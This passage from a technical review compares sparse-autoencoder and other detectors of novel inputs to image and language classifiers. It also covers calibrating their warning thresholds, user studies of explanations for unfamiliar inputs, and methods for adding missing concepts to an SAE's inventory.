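With a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, SAID had an average AUROC of 92.4% and an average FPR95 of 26.4% over eight collections with semantic shift (the caption to the results says nine). The best averages among the seven older detectors were 89.4% and 33.9%. But SAID's averages include three collections that look nothing like ImageNet photographs (handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and medical images of COVID-19 patients), and its AUROC was above 98% on all three. On SSB-Hard, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's, its AUROC was 72.6%. Its FPR95 there was 83.8%, compared with 95% for random scores, so it caught few of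 these images at the usual threshold.

The results were weaker with ResNet-50. SAID's average AUROC of 89.6% was barely above ViM's 89.3%, and its FPR95 of 30.5% was slightly worse than ViM's 29.3%. On SSB-Hard, where a plausible wrong name is most likely, SAID's AUROC was 64.3%, compared with 72.5% for the simplest detector, the largest logit.

The final layer was best for detecting novelty in NINCO, which contains unfamiliar objects, and ImageNet-R, which shows known objects as artworks. Earlier layers were better for surface patterns and for photographs with added blur or noise. In the final layer, these corrupted photographs largely overlapped with clean ones, while in layers 4 and 7 they formed separate groups by type of corruption.

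These results do not show a clean split between early layers responding to changes of appearance and late layers responding to new content, because surface patterns count as new content and artworks as a change of appearance. Karmacharya and colleagues also warn that an unusual result in a late layer may be caused by a difference that arose earlier.

Using several layers improved detection on every collection, but a detector based on the nearest training examples gained even more from the extra layers, including when it used raw activations without an SAE. Part of SAID's advantage therefore comes from using more layers, which does not require concepts.

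SAID's explanation also covers only a small fraction of the concepts that determine its score. Each SAE for the vision transformer keeps 128 or 384 of its 2,048 concepts active, and all of them affect the cosine similarity. In the concept-agreement test, the judge saw only the top three names from each layer. Those names could all be ordinary for the class even when many weaker concepts together lowered the similarity enough to flag the image.

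### Comparing only the core concepts

Oh and colleagues' detector in *Sparsity as a Key* uses one SAE, on the final layer of a vision transformer. For each class, they average the concept scores of its training images and take the 15% of concepts with the highest averages (1,152 of 7,680) as the class's core concepts. The detector rescales the input's scores on these concepts to sum to 1, giving a profile P, and does the same with the class averages, giving Q. The novelty score is the KL divergence D(P‖Q), the measure Ponde and colleagues used to compare images with a blueprint.

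Novel images activate core concepts selectively. Oh and colleagues found that photographs of unfamiliar plants that the network had classified as flowerpots activated the core concepts of flowerpots, though less strongly than real flowerpots did, and hardly activated those of rosehips. The plant photographs' scores were also spread more evenly across concepts, whereas a few concepts dominate the scores of a real class member. The weaker activation fits the familiarity hypothesis, but the detector, like SAID's cosine similarity, ignores overall strength and compares only how the scores are distributed across concepts.

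Bendale and Boult found that some unknown images had a nearly normal pattern of logits but a low overall level, so they also reject images whose highest class probability is low. They object to cosine distance because it depends only on an activation's direction, not its strength, and so does not limit open space risk.

The table compares the two SAE detectors on the same type of vision transformer. It also includes MDS++, an improved version of the Mahalanobis distance that uses no concepts. Oh and colleagues ran MDS++ themselves. Each cell gives AUROC and FPR95 in per cent.

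| Unfamiliar images | SAID | Core concepts (Oh and colleagues) | MDS++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 72.6 / 83.8 | 72.2 / 82.4 | 74.0 / 84.0 |
| NINCO | 87.3 / 47.8 | 85.7 / 48.1 | 88.6 / 44.9 |
| iNaturalist | 96.4 / 15.2 | 95.2 / 17.8 | 97.2 / 12.0 |
| Textures | 95.3 / 20.2 | 91.1 / 30.4 | 90.6 / 31.4 |
| OpenImage-O | 92.9 / 26.9 | 92.1 / 26.0 | 93.1 / 25.2 |
| Average | 88.9 / 38.8 | 87.3 / 41.0 | 88.7 / 39.5 |

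MDS++ nearly matches SAID on average and has a higher AUROC on every collection except Textures. Concepts therefore seem to add little to detection. Their benefit is that a person can, in principle, see which concepts in an input are unusual. Oh and colleagues have not yet provided this benefit, because they did not identify what each entry in their SAE represents.

The two groups reached opposite results on cosine similarity. Karmacharya and colleagues found that it worked best, while Oh and colleagues found that it worked worst, with an average AUROC of 81.4%, compared with 85.3% for Euclidean distance and 87.3% for the KL divergence. One possible reason is that SAID compares all the concepts, while Oh and colleagues compare only the core ones. If stripes and grass are the core concepts for zebras, a comparison limited to them ignores hedge and gravel, and the activation (3, 0, 4) looks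 like that of a plain striped image. In a Top-K SAE, such extra concepts can still affect the comparison indirectly by pushing core concepts out of the top K. The SAEs also differ in size and in the layers they cover, so only a test of both measures on the same SAEs could settle the question.

### Adding the missing concepts and watching the answer

Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, change the input's activation instead of comparing profiles. They take the 20 SAE concepts with the highest average scores for the predicted class and combine the concepts' vectors into one. They then add a multiple of this vector to the activation and measure how much the class's logit rises. A large rise suggests that the input lacked those concepts.

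The method works because a vision transformer normalises its final activation before computing the logits. As a simplification, suppose the network divides the activation by its length and uses the first number of the result, which represents stripes, as the zebra logit. Adding 1 to the stripes in (3, 0, 0) leaves the logit at 1. The same addition raises the logit from 0.60 to 0.71 for (3, 0, 4). For (0.2, 0, 4), which has almost no stripes, it raises the logit from 0.05 to 0.29.

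Chhetri and colleagues tested the method on medical images. For retinal scans, they trained a network on healthy eyes and one disease, then tested it on two other conditions. The AUROC was 93.7%, compared with 90.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. The FPR95 was 24.8%, so at the usual threshold the method would accept about a quarter of the scans showing an unfamiliar condition. For tissue slides, the AUROC was 95.3%, compared with 94.7% for the best alternative. For images of the digestive tract, it was 79.6%, compared with 84.1% for the Mahalanobis distance. Chhetri and colleagues attribute this lower result to the small training set, whose 2,400 images may have been too few for the SAE to learn good concepts for each class, even after they had trained it on a larger collection.

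They also showed a clinical expert groups of familiar images that strongly activated the same concept, each with one unfamiliar image included, without saying which image was unfamiliar. The expert found features shared by the familiar images, such as the opening of the appendix, and picked out the unfamiliar image that lacked them. This supports the interpretation of those concepts. But the researchers had chosen unfamiliar images that barely activated the concept, so the exercise does not show how often novel images lack the usual concepts.

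### Why near-novel classes look normal

All these detectors depend on a novel input lacking some of the concepts usual for its predicted class, or having concepts that are unusual for it. An unfamiliar breed of dog may have nearly all the usual concepts and few, if any, unusual ones, so the detectors may miss it.

Suppose a class has ten equally strong concepts. A novel class that shares nine of them and has one other in place of the tenth will have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the first class's profile. One that shares two and has eight others will have a similarity of 0.2. Familiar images also vary, because a dog may be partly hidden or photographed from behind. A threshold low enough to accept familiar images with similarities down to 0.8 will also accept the novel class at 0.9, but it will reject the one at 0.2.

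The profiles of real classes can be even more similar. In the SAE that Oh and colleagues trained, the average profiles of Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies have a cosine similarity of 0.94, while those of a Shih-Tzu and a passenger car have a similarity of 0.03. The network had learned to separate the two similar breeds, so their profiles might have been even more alike if one breed had been absent from its training data.

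Bendale and Boult acknowledged this limit in 2015. They expected OpenMax to miss unknown classes that differ only slightly from known ones, such as another type of shark. SAEs do not seem to have removed the limit, since both SAE detectors in the table accepted more than 80% of the SSB-Hard images. The retinal scans show that detection can work much better for some closely related classes, at least when only two classes are known.

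Shin and Kim propose a method that finds the directions along which a class's training images vary, then checks whether an input falls in the dense part of the region they cover. A near-novel image may have all the features usual for the class but in slightly different proportions, which a comparison with the class average could miss. They add this signal to an existing detector instead of replacing it, because a single score that improves detection of near-novel images usually worsens detection of distant ones.

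A near-novel input that goes undetected may still have a good explanation. If an Eskimo dog activates "pointed ears", "thick fur" and "snow", all three names may be correct even though no concept distinguishes it from a husky. The failure is more serious when the missing concept is important, such as the sign of a new disease on an otherwise ordinary scan.

### Testing a batch of inputs

Some shifts can be detected only across many inputs. Suppose 2% of familiar images activate the concept "hedge". A single new image that activates it is unremarkable. But if 60 of the next 1,000 images activate it, instead of the expected 20, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because the standard deviation of the count is only about 4.4. The network may have begun to receive a new kind of object that partly matches the inventory's "hedge" concept.

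Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) developed a general test of this kind in *Explanation Shift*. They compute explanations for a set of familiar inputs and a batch of new ones, then train a classifier to tell the two sets of explanations apart. If the classifier's AUROC on held-out explanations is close to 50%, the model treats both sets of inputs similarly. If it is well above 50%, the explanations differ, and the classifier's weights show which parts differ most.

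Their explanations are Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the input's features. In one experiment, a model predicted the product of two numbers. In the new data, each number kept its distribution, but the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2. Each pair of numbers could easily have come from the old data. With 50,000 samples, statistical tests on each number separately found no difference (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but the same tests on the Shapley values found a clear one (p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷).

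A classifier trained on the raw inputs would also have found the new correlation. But explanations have the advantage of staying the same when only features the model does not use change, as Mougan and colleagues found when they shifted a feature unrelated to the answer. This is also a weakness for detecting missing concepts, because a new object that the network does not use would not change the explanation.

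Explanations can also reveal a change that doesn't show in the predictions. In another experiment, the model added two numbers, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. Swapping the two ranges changed each number's contribution but not the distribution of the sums. Similarly, a classifier could keep labelling 5% of its images "zebra" while the concepts behind that label changed.

Mougan and colleagues also trained a model on Californian census data from 2014 to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then applied it to 2018 data from places including California and Puerto Rico. The explanations changed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. The method does not need correct answers for the new data, but without them it cannot show whether the model has become less accurate.

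They tested only tabular data and left open whether the approach works for images and text. Concept scores could replace Shapley values, but a batch test would still not identify which inputs contain something new, and a season with more photographs of real hedges would trigger the same alarm. The test also detects novel content only if it is common enough to change the overall distribution. A single case of an unknown disease among 1,000 scans would have almost no effect.

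## Setting a threshold and telling the user that no concept fits

A detector gives each input a score, but someone still has to choose the score below which the user gets a warning. AUROC doesn't help much with this choice because it summarises performance over all thresholds. Users care about how many warnings are wrong and how many novel inputs get no warning at the chosen threshold.

### Why many flags are false

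Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs, 100 of them novel, and its threshold rejects 5% of familiar inputs. It will flag 45 of the 900 familiar inputs, however good the detector is. The FPR95 is the share of novel inputs it will fail to flag at that threshold. For SAID with a vision transformer, Karmacharya and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 26.4% on average and 83.8% on SSB-Hard. The table applies both figures to this system and to one that receives only 10 novel inputs in 1,000.

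| Novel inputs | FPR95 | Familiar inputs flagged | Novel inputs flagged | Novel inputs missed | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.4% | 45 | 74 | 26 | 38% |
| 100 | 83.8% | 45 | 16 | 84 | 74% |
| 10 | 26.4% | 50 | 7 | 3 | 87% |
| 10 | 83.8% | 50 | 2 | 8 | 97% |

In the first row, a person who checks every flagged input needs about 1.6 checks to find each novel one. That number rises to nearly 8 in the third row and about 32 in the last. A hospital looking for signs of an unknown disease might accept 32 checks, but users of a photo-sorting app would soon ignore the warnings.

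The absence of a flag can also be weak evidence that an input is not novel. In the second row, 9% of the unflagged inputs are novel, compared with 10% of all inputs.

A stricter standard for flagging reduces false flags but misses more novel inputs. When novel inputs are rare, the standard has to be very strict. If 10 inputs in 1,000 are novel and only 10% of flags may be false, then even a system that catches all 10 can wrongly flag only about one in 900 familiar inputs.

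### What calibration can guarantee

Developers can limit false flags without having seen a single novel input. One way is conformal calibration, which compares each new input with n familiar inputs that the developers kept out of training. If low scores mean unfamiliar, the new input's p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration inputs with the same or a lower score) / (n + 1).

If 19 of 999 calibration images score as low as a new image, its p-value is 20/1,000, or 2%. A system that flags every input with a p-value of 5% or less will, on average, flag at most 5% of familiar inputs. This is true even if the detector can't tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The calibration images must be new to the SAE as well as the network, because an SAE usually reconstructs its training images better than others. A threshold based on training images would flag too many familiar inputs.

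The 5% false-flag rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected, so the rate for the set they have may be higher or lower. The standard deviation of the rate across sets is about 0.7 percentage points with 999 calibration images and 2.2 points with 99. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) therefore also gives an upper bound on the false-flag rate that holds for every threshold at once, with a chosen level of confidence.

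Flagging at most 5% of familiar inputs does not limit the share of flags that are false, which reached 97% in the table. The expected value of this share is the false discovery rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains how to control it when a system tests many inputs together. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most qk/m, where q is the target rate. It then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. The p-values are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set, but Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate under this kind of dependence.

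With 1,000 inputs and a target of 10%, the procedure can flag 50 inputs if all their p-values are at most 0.5%. To flag one input alone, it needs a p-value of at most 0.01%, which requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs. The false discovery rate is also only an average, so a rate of 10% could mean nine batches with no false flags and a tenth in which every flag is false. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the actual share of false flags instead of its average.

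None of these methods limits the number of novel inputs that the system misses. A system that flags nothing has no false flags, so it meets any target for false flags. To limit misses, developers would need to know how future novel inputs will score. If dogs produce the same activations as cats, about 95% of dogs will pass this threshold, however many cats are in the calibration set. At the same threshold, SAID missed 3.5% of handwritten digits and 83.8% of SSB-Hard. Developers can leave a known class out of training and measure how often the detector misses it, but the result may not apply to other classes.

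People can also construct inputs to look familiar. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* by slightly altering images of novel objects.

The guarantee covers inputs from the same distribution as the calibration set. If fences are common in that set but missing from the inventory, their residuals will count as normal, making fences less likely to be flagged. Developers who want to detect missing concepts should therefore calibrate on inputs that a person has checked against the inventory. Photographs of known objects from a new camera may also be falsely flagged far more than 5% of the time, because they no longer come from the calibration distribution.

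### A missing concept is not the same as a wrong answer

Users may take a warning about the explanation as a warning about the answer, but the explanation can be wrong when the answer is right, and vice versa. In the tench experiment, a classifier using DINOv3's activations could have recognised the fish while an SAE with no concept for it produced only concept names from other classes. Conversely, a network can misclassify an Eskimo dog as a husky while the concepts in the explanation, "pointed ears" and "thick fur", both fit the picture.

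Explanations that do not use concepts can also fail even when the classifier's answer is right. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, tested heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced a classifier. They used camera-trap photographs of wild animals from several locations. When the location was new to the classifier, the average fidelity of the maps fell from 0.778 to 0.584. Even when the classifier named the animal correctly, some maps highlighted tree branches as well as the animal. One training method designed to cope with new settings raised fidelity at new locations slightly, to 0.597, while another lowered it to 0.520.

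Concepts can help detect wrong answers, but this is a different task from detecting missing concepts. In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) list K visual attributes for each class, such as "humps on back" for camels, and use CLIP to score an image against the attributes of every class. The simpler version of their method measures confidence as the share of the K highest-scoring attributes that belong to the predicted class. If K is 4, the predicted class is camel and three of the top four attributes belong to camels, the confidence is 75%. On ImageNet, this method accepted 69.2% of wrong answers at the threshold that accepted 95% of right ones, compared with 72.9% for the highest softmax probability. An unknown animal with most of a camel's attributes would get a high confidence, so the method could easily miss a novel concept.

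Detectors that compare an input with its predicted class tend to confuse a wrong answer with a missing concept, as with the horse labelled "collie". Choi and colleagues report that classifier mistakes were the most common cause of their detectors' errors. They suggest comparing the horse's concepts with the usual ones for horses, since a close match would point to a wrong answer. But this comparison can fail on unusual members of known classes. This horse was unusual for a horse too, and they suggest adding more varied horses to the training data.

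Similar training examples can also help a person tell the cases apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025), a network classified an oddly written 5 as a 0, and the detector flagged the input. The nearest training examples from the predicted class looked quite different from the input, but the nearest from any other class were 5s that clearly resembled it. A person could see from these 5s that the input was a known digit and that the network had misclassified it.

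A flagged input also does not always need to go to a person. The system in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) passes unfamiliar cases to a human, but its developers can adjust how unfamiliar a case must be, since the model may still do better than the person on cases only slightly outside its training data.

In a concept bottleneck model, the explanation is harder to separate from the answer, because the model uses any wrong concepts to compute its answer unless a person corrects them.

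### Three ways to report a poor fit

A system that flags the Moon photograph could withhold CRAFT's explanation, show it along with the share it leaves unexplained, or withhold only the wrong name, "ski pants".

Withholding the whole explanation removes the wrong name but also the useful one, "dirt". In the first row of the earlier table, it would also remove the explanations of 45 familiar inputs, and many of those explanations were probably fine. Withholding seems reasonable when a wrong name could do serious harm and a person will examine the input anyway. The system should still tell the user that no concept fits, because a blank space could look like a software fault.

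Showing the unexplained share alongside all the concept names warns the user that something is missing, but doesn't show which names are wrong. A figure such as 64% is also hard to interpret alone, because familiar inputs are partly unexplained too. The p-value gives a comparison, such as "only 2% of familiar images leave this much unexplained". Some users will misread this as a 2% chance that the image is familiar. That could be badly wrong, because most flagged images are familiar when novel inputs are rare.

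A score on a familiar scale may be easier to read but can mislead in other ways. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) converts detector scores to a "confidence score" from 0 to 100 for a user study. Inputs inside a threshold that includes 95% of familiar examples score 90 to 100, and all others score below 90. An input that scores 89 has therefore failed the test, although most people would probably consider 89 high. The word "confidence" also suggests that the answer is likely to be right, but the score measures only how familiar the input is.

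Withholding individual concept names could keep "dirt" and remove "ski pants", but each name would need its own test. Developers could collect familiar images that a person agrees show a concept, then withhold its name from any new image that scores lower than 95% of them. With 12 names per image, as in the concept-agreement test, this would remove at least one correct name from 46% of familiar images, assuming errors are independent. Withholding each correct name only about 0.4% of the time, instead of 5%, would reduce that share to 5%, but more wrong names would remain. A minimum score also doesn't remove wrong names when novel content raises a concept's score, as with the tilted stripes vector.

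If "ski pants" were removed without explanation, the user would see only "dirt" and might think the photograph showed nothing else. The most informative report would probably keep each name that passes its own test and add that much of the activation remains unexplained.

### How people respond to explanations of unfamiliar inputs

Evidence from users is limited, and much of it concerns other kinds of explanation. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, the classifier's labels, and attributions (heat maps of the parts of an image that influenced the label). They then rated from 1 to 5 whether the classifier was ready for sale. One classifier was normal, and others had faults, such as being trained on random labels or relying on backgrounds.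 Another condition tested a normal classifier on photographs of breeds that were not in its training data.

In the unfamiliar condition, participants based their decision not to recommend the classifier on its wrong labels rather than on the attributions. The classifier that relied on backgrounds was a better test of the attributions because its labels did not reveal the fault. Most participants noticed that its maps highlighted unexpected parts of the image, but some still recommended it. Its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the three types of map, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the normal classifier.

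Users may find it hard to spot a problem from the maps alone. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of clothing images from a network trained on clothing with maps from networks trained on other things. Some of the maps looked alike, although they ranked the importance of the pixels quite differently. A plausible map is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned about the object.

Participants could reject the wrong labels because they could recognise the dogs. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people without such knowledge might behave differently. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) tested people on familiar digits and on digits in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. They recognised 1,140 of 1,144 correct classifications as correct for the familiar digits, but only 988 of 1,097 for Kannada, and had much more difficulty spotting wrong ones. The Kannada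 digits were unfamiliar only to the people, but a novel input may well be unfamiliar to the classifier too.

In a much larger study, *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested whether explanations help people make better decisions when the inputs are unfamiliar to the model. Each of its three tasks had 1,296 participants. In two tasks, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release, and in the third, they guessed a person's profession from a biography. The models had learned only from older defendants or longer biographies, so younger defendants and shorter biographies were unfamiliar. In most conditions, participants saw the model's most important features highlighted, and some could also change a defendant's details or delete words to see how the prediction responded.

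People working with the model did worse than the model alone on familiar cases in all three tasks. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, but people with the model never did significantly better than the model alone. On one set of defendants, the model's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 55.0%, which made it easier to match. Interactive explanations did not improve decisions, although participants in the two defendant tasks found them more useful. The explanations may even have reinforced existing biases, because participants who used them were more likely to focus on age and race.

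People also did not consistently trust the model less on unfamiliar cases. They agreed with it less often about unfamiliar defendants but more often about unfamiliar biographies. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) cites a study by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on a model more on unfamiliar inputs, even though it performed worse on them. It seems unsafe to assume that users will become cautious without a warning, and explanations may not make them more cautious either. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes several in which explanations improved decisions and one in which they made people worse at spotting wrong predictions.

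No user study seems to have tested concept explanations on inputs whose content is missing from the inventory. The closest evidence comes from studies of whether people notice when the concepts given for ordinary inputs match them poorly. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 participants photographs of people near railway tracks, with a simulated AI's judgement of whether each situation was dangerous. Five other photographs represented the concept behind each judgement. Participants rated the AI on a scale from 0 to 100.

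Participants gave an average rating of 60.1 when all five photographs matched the original in the person's distance from the tracks, and 48.5 when only two or three did, so they noticed when an important feature did not match. But 40 of the 59 participants had no clear preference about whether the background matched, and 14 preferred a matching background, even though the instructions had warned about too much similarity. A matching background suggests that the AI relies on something irrelevant.

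Users can also notice a mismatch without recognising whether it is an error. In Müller's earlier study, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), some concept photographs showed a broader category, such as people doing various things on the tracks when the original showed someone walking. Others consistently showed the wrong action, such as standing. Participants rated both equally low. They might likewise reject "clothing" for a spacesuit as readily as "ski pants", although "clothing" is correct. Users in both studies saw photographs of each concept, and a wrong name may be harder to notice without them.

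Choi and colleagues did not run a user study, but they explain why explanations of novelty are hard to test. With an ordinary classifier, people can guess which concepts should support an answer and compare their guesses with the explanation. To judge a novelty detector, they need a sense of everything the model has learned, which a few examples can hardly give them.

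## Adding the missing concepts to the inventory

A warning that no concept fits an input helps with that input, but similar inputs will cause the same problem until developers add the missing concept. How they can add it depends partly on why it was missing.

### How an inventory inherits gaps from its data

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two probe datasets to explain the same network, a ResNet18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene. A probe dataset is the set of labelled images from which a method takes its concepts. With ADE20k, a simple method explained the class "hockey arena" by "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard". With Pascal, it explained the same class by "plaything" and "road", presumably because Pascal had no closer labels.

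Using the two datasets also produced very different names for 60 of 123 neurons. Neuron 239 was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The concept activation vectors differed too. Across 32 concepts that both datasets contain, the two vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, although each vector identified its concept well in its own dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' make-up is responsible, since dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This should help with familiar inputs, but it can't supply concepts for content missing from both the probe dataset and the training data.

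SAEs depend on their data in the same way. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a 2024 interim report, concerns the direction that represents refusing a request in a small chat model. SAEs trained on web text could not rebuild this direction from a few entries, so the concept was either missing from their inventories or scattered across many entries. The model itself already represented refusal, so the remedy was to train a new SAE on chat data.

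An SAE's size also affects which concepts it covers. *Resurrecting the Salmon* recounts that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million entries had entries for only about 60% of them. A larger SAE will not necessarily fill such gaps. In a toy example from *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), the activations lie on a circle, and an SAE can keep reducing its error by dividing the circle among 4, 8 or 24 entries, possibly at the expense of rarer concepts. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, trace other gaps to the design of SAEs, which favours some kinds of concept over others, so more data may not fill them.

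### Training an add-on SAE on the residuals

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, add concepts for a new field without changing the old ones. Their method, SAE Boost, works as follows:

1. Take an SAE trained on general text and freeze it.
2. Run text from the new field through the language model and compute the residual e = a − â for each activation a.
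3. Train a smaller, add-on SAE to predict e from a, with a limit on how many of its entries can be active.
4. In use, give each activation to both SAEs and add their outputs, â + ê.

The add-on has no constant term in its decoder, so it contributes nothing when none of its entries is active.

With inventory A from the earlier examples, the activation (3, 0, 4) leaves the residual (0, 0, 4). The add-on can learn the missing direction (0, 0, 1) from enough such residuals. With inventory B, hedge and gravel already reproduce the activation, so the residual is zero and the add-on can't learn the missing direction from it. SAE Boost can therefore miss a concept that the old inventory reproduces as a blend of wrong ones.

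Koriagin and colleagues tested the method on two language models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each add-on, which had 1,024 entries, on a billion tokens from one field. The table gives the explained variance, which is the percentage of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces.

| New field | Qwen, old SAE | Qwen, with add-on | Llama, old SAE | Llama, with add-on |
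|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1 | 71.6 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| Russian text | 45.5 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 71.3 |
| UN debates | 69.3 | 77.4 | 66.8 | 75.6 |

The old Qwen SAE explained 71.9% of the variance on general web text, so the add-on brought Russian up to about the same level. The largest gain was for Japanese, from 34.8% to 69.5%. The add-ons changed the explained variance on general text by less than 1%, and it was still about 71.5% on Qwen with all three in use at once.

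An add-on trained on fewer than 100 million tokens reduced the explained variance on general text by up to 31%, because its poorly formed entries interfered with the old reconstruction. The interference became minimal after about 200 million tokens.

Koriagin and colleagues also tested other ways of updating the SAE. When they continued training the whole SAE on UN debates, it explained 85.0% of the variance there, more than SAE Boost, but only 51.5% on general text. When they instead added 1,024 entries to the old SAE and trained only those, it did slightly better than SAE Boost on Russian text (74.1% against 72.5%), but it activated 71 concepts per token instead of 62 and fitted general text slightly worse.

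### Whether the explanations improve

Better reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose concept vectors started out random and could change only slightly. When reconstructions from these restricted versions replaced the original activations, the language model predicted text about as well as it did with reconstructions from fully trained ReLU SAEs.

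Koriagin and colleagues offer more direct evidence. The closest match in the old SAE to one new entry, for hydrogen chemistry, was an entry for personal relationships, so the old inventory seems to have had nothing similar. Descriptions of the new entries were also better at predicting which texts would activate them, with an average score of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the old entries. But the researchers tested the new entries on chemistry and the old ones on web text, which may account for some of the difference.

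The old names remain in the explanation after the update. On chemistry text, the Qwen SAE activated 47 entries per token before the update, and the two SAEs together activated 52 afterward. The frozen SAE scores its entries as it did before, so any name that was wrong is still wrong. If the system displays only the few strongest concepts, the five or so new ones may not appear. Developers would need a rule for when a new entry replaces an old name.

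### SAEs trained on a single field

Developers can also build a separate inventory for each field. *Resurrecting the Salmon* trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained roughly 15% to 20% more of the variance in Gemma 2's activations on medical text than general SAEs of the same size and sparsity.

Their entries were also more specific, and included infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the ear. The general SAE's examples on medical text included the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". The labels fitted well in both cases, with F1 scores above 0.9. An explanation of a medical text based on a general inventory can therefore be correct without mentioning the disease.

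Because the medical SAEs left a smaller and more nonlinear residual, the researchers conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the concepts a field requires. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because blends of wrong concepts can also leave little residual. About 183,000 of the 195,000 examples came from medical entrance exams, so the inventory could still lack concepts found in hospital notes.

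A system that receives several kinds of text would need an inventory for each and a way to choose between them. The model must also have learned something about the field the new texts come from. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites evidence that SAEs trained on random or out-of-distribution data often capture quirks of the dataset instead of patterns in the model. If that happens, a new entry could describe the new texts without describing how the model processes them.

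### Discovering a concept and detecting it

Once someone has named a missing concept, an SAE may not be the best way to detect it. Kantamneni et al. (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a tweet is happy. Classifiers using SAE scores did no better overall than those using the language model's activations directly. One reason, given in *Position* by Peng, Movva and colleagues, is that an SAE's reconstruction of an activation cannot contain more information about the text than the activation itself.

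Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. They describe a study of what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the entries that best predicted clicks, and had a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

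Unreliable entries do less damage in this kind of work. Suppose an entry for "surprise" activates on only half of the surprising headlines. Once researchers have labeled all the headlines for surprise themselves, they can test whether surprise predicts clicks without the SAE's scores. A live system that used the same entry to detect surprise would miss half the cases.

The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because Kantamneni et al. found that simple methods also matched SAEs at spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, which are forms of discovery. In an online exchange reposted by the interpretability researcher Sam Marks, one participant says that SAE researchers originally also hoped for a crisp and ideally complete list of a model's concepts. The participant adds that finding unknown concepts "remains promising but is a weaker claim alone". Marks replied that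 the probing experiments do not really test crispness.

When a deployed monitor detects and names the concepts in each input, its users see any wrong names before anyone can check them. If Peng and colleagues are right, SAEs are better suited to finding missing concepts between updates than to this live detection. Developers could train an SAE on data that include the flagged inputs, look for entries that are unusually active in them, and confirm each proposed concept by labelling examples. They could then train a simple classifier to detect the concept in the live system. Peng and colleagues do not test this arrangement.

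### Learnable entries beside a fixed dictionary

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, define concepts in the input instead of in the activations. In one of their applications, the inputs are mass spectra of mixed microbes, and the dictionary contains 1,104 reference spectra from 23 cultured microbes. For each input x, their method, DictXAI, finds a short list of scores α by sparse coding. It puts whatever is left over into an extra entry, d₀, which exists only for that input:

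x = α₁d₁ + … + α_K d_K + d₀.

The sum reproduces the input exactly, so the method can divide the network's answer among all the entries, including d₀. If the residual raises the answer from 6 to 10, as in the earlier zebra example, the method can attribute 4 of the 10 to unnamed content.

A microbe missing from the library still has no entry of its own. Schnake and colleagues suggest that developers could "in principle" add learnable entries beside the fixed ones, to absorb the remaining variation while the known entries keep their meaning. They did not test this, but SAE Boost applies a similar idea to activations.

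In their experiments with handwritten digits, a dictionary of 800 learned entries reconstructed the digits with about half the error of one with roughly 10,000 entries defined by a formula. But the formula specifies the position, size and angle of each stroke, while a learned entry comes with no description. Schnake and colleagues also warn that learned entries may overfit when examples are scarce, as they are for a new microbe.

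### Collecting enough examples

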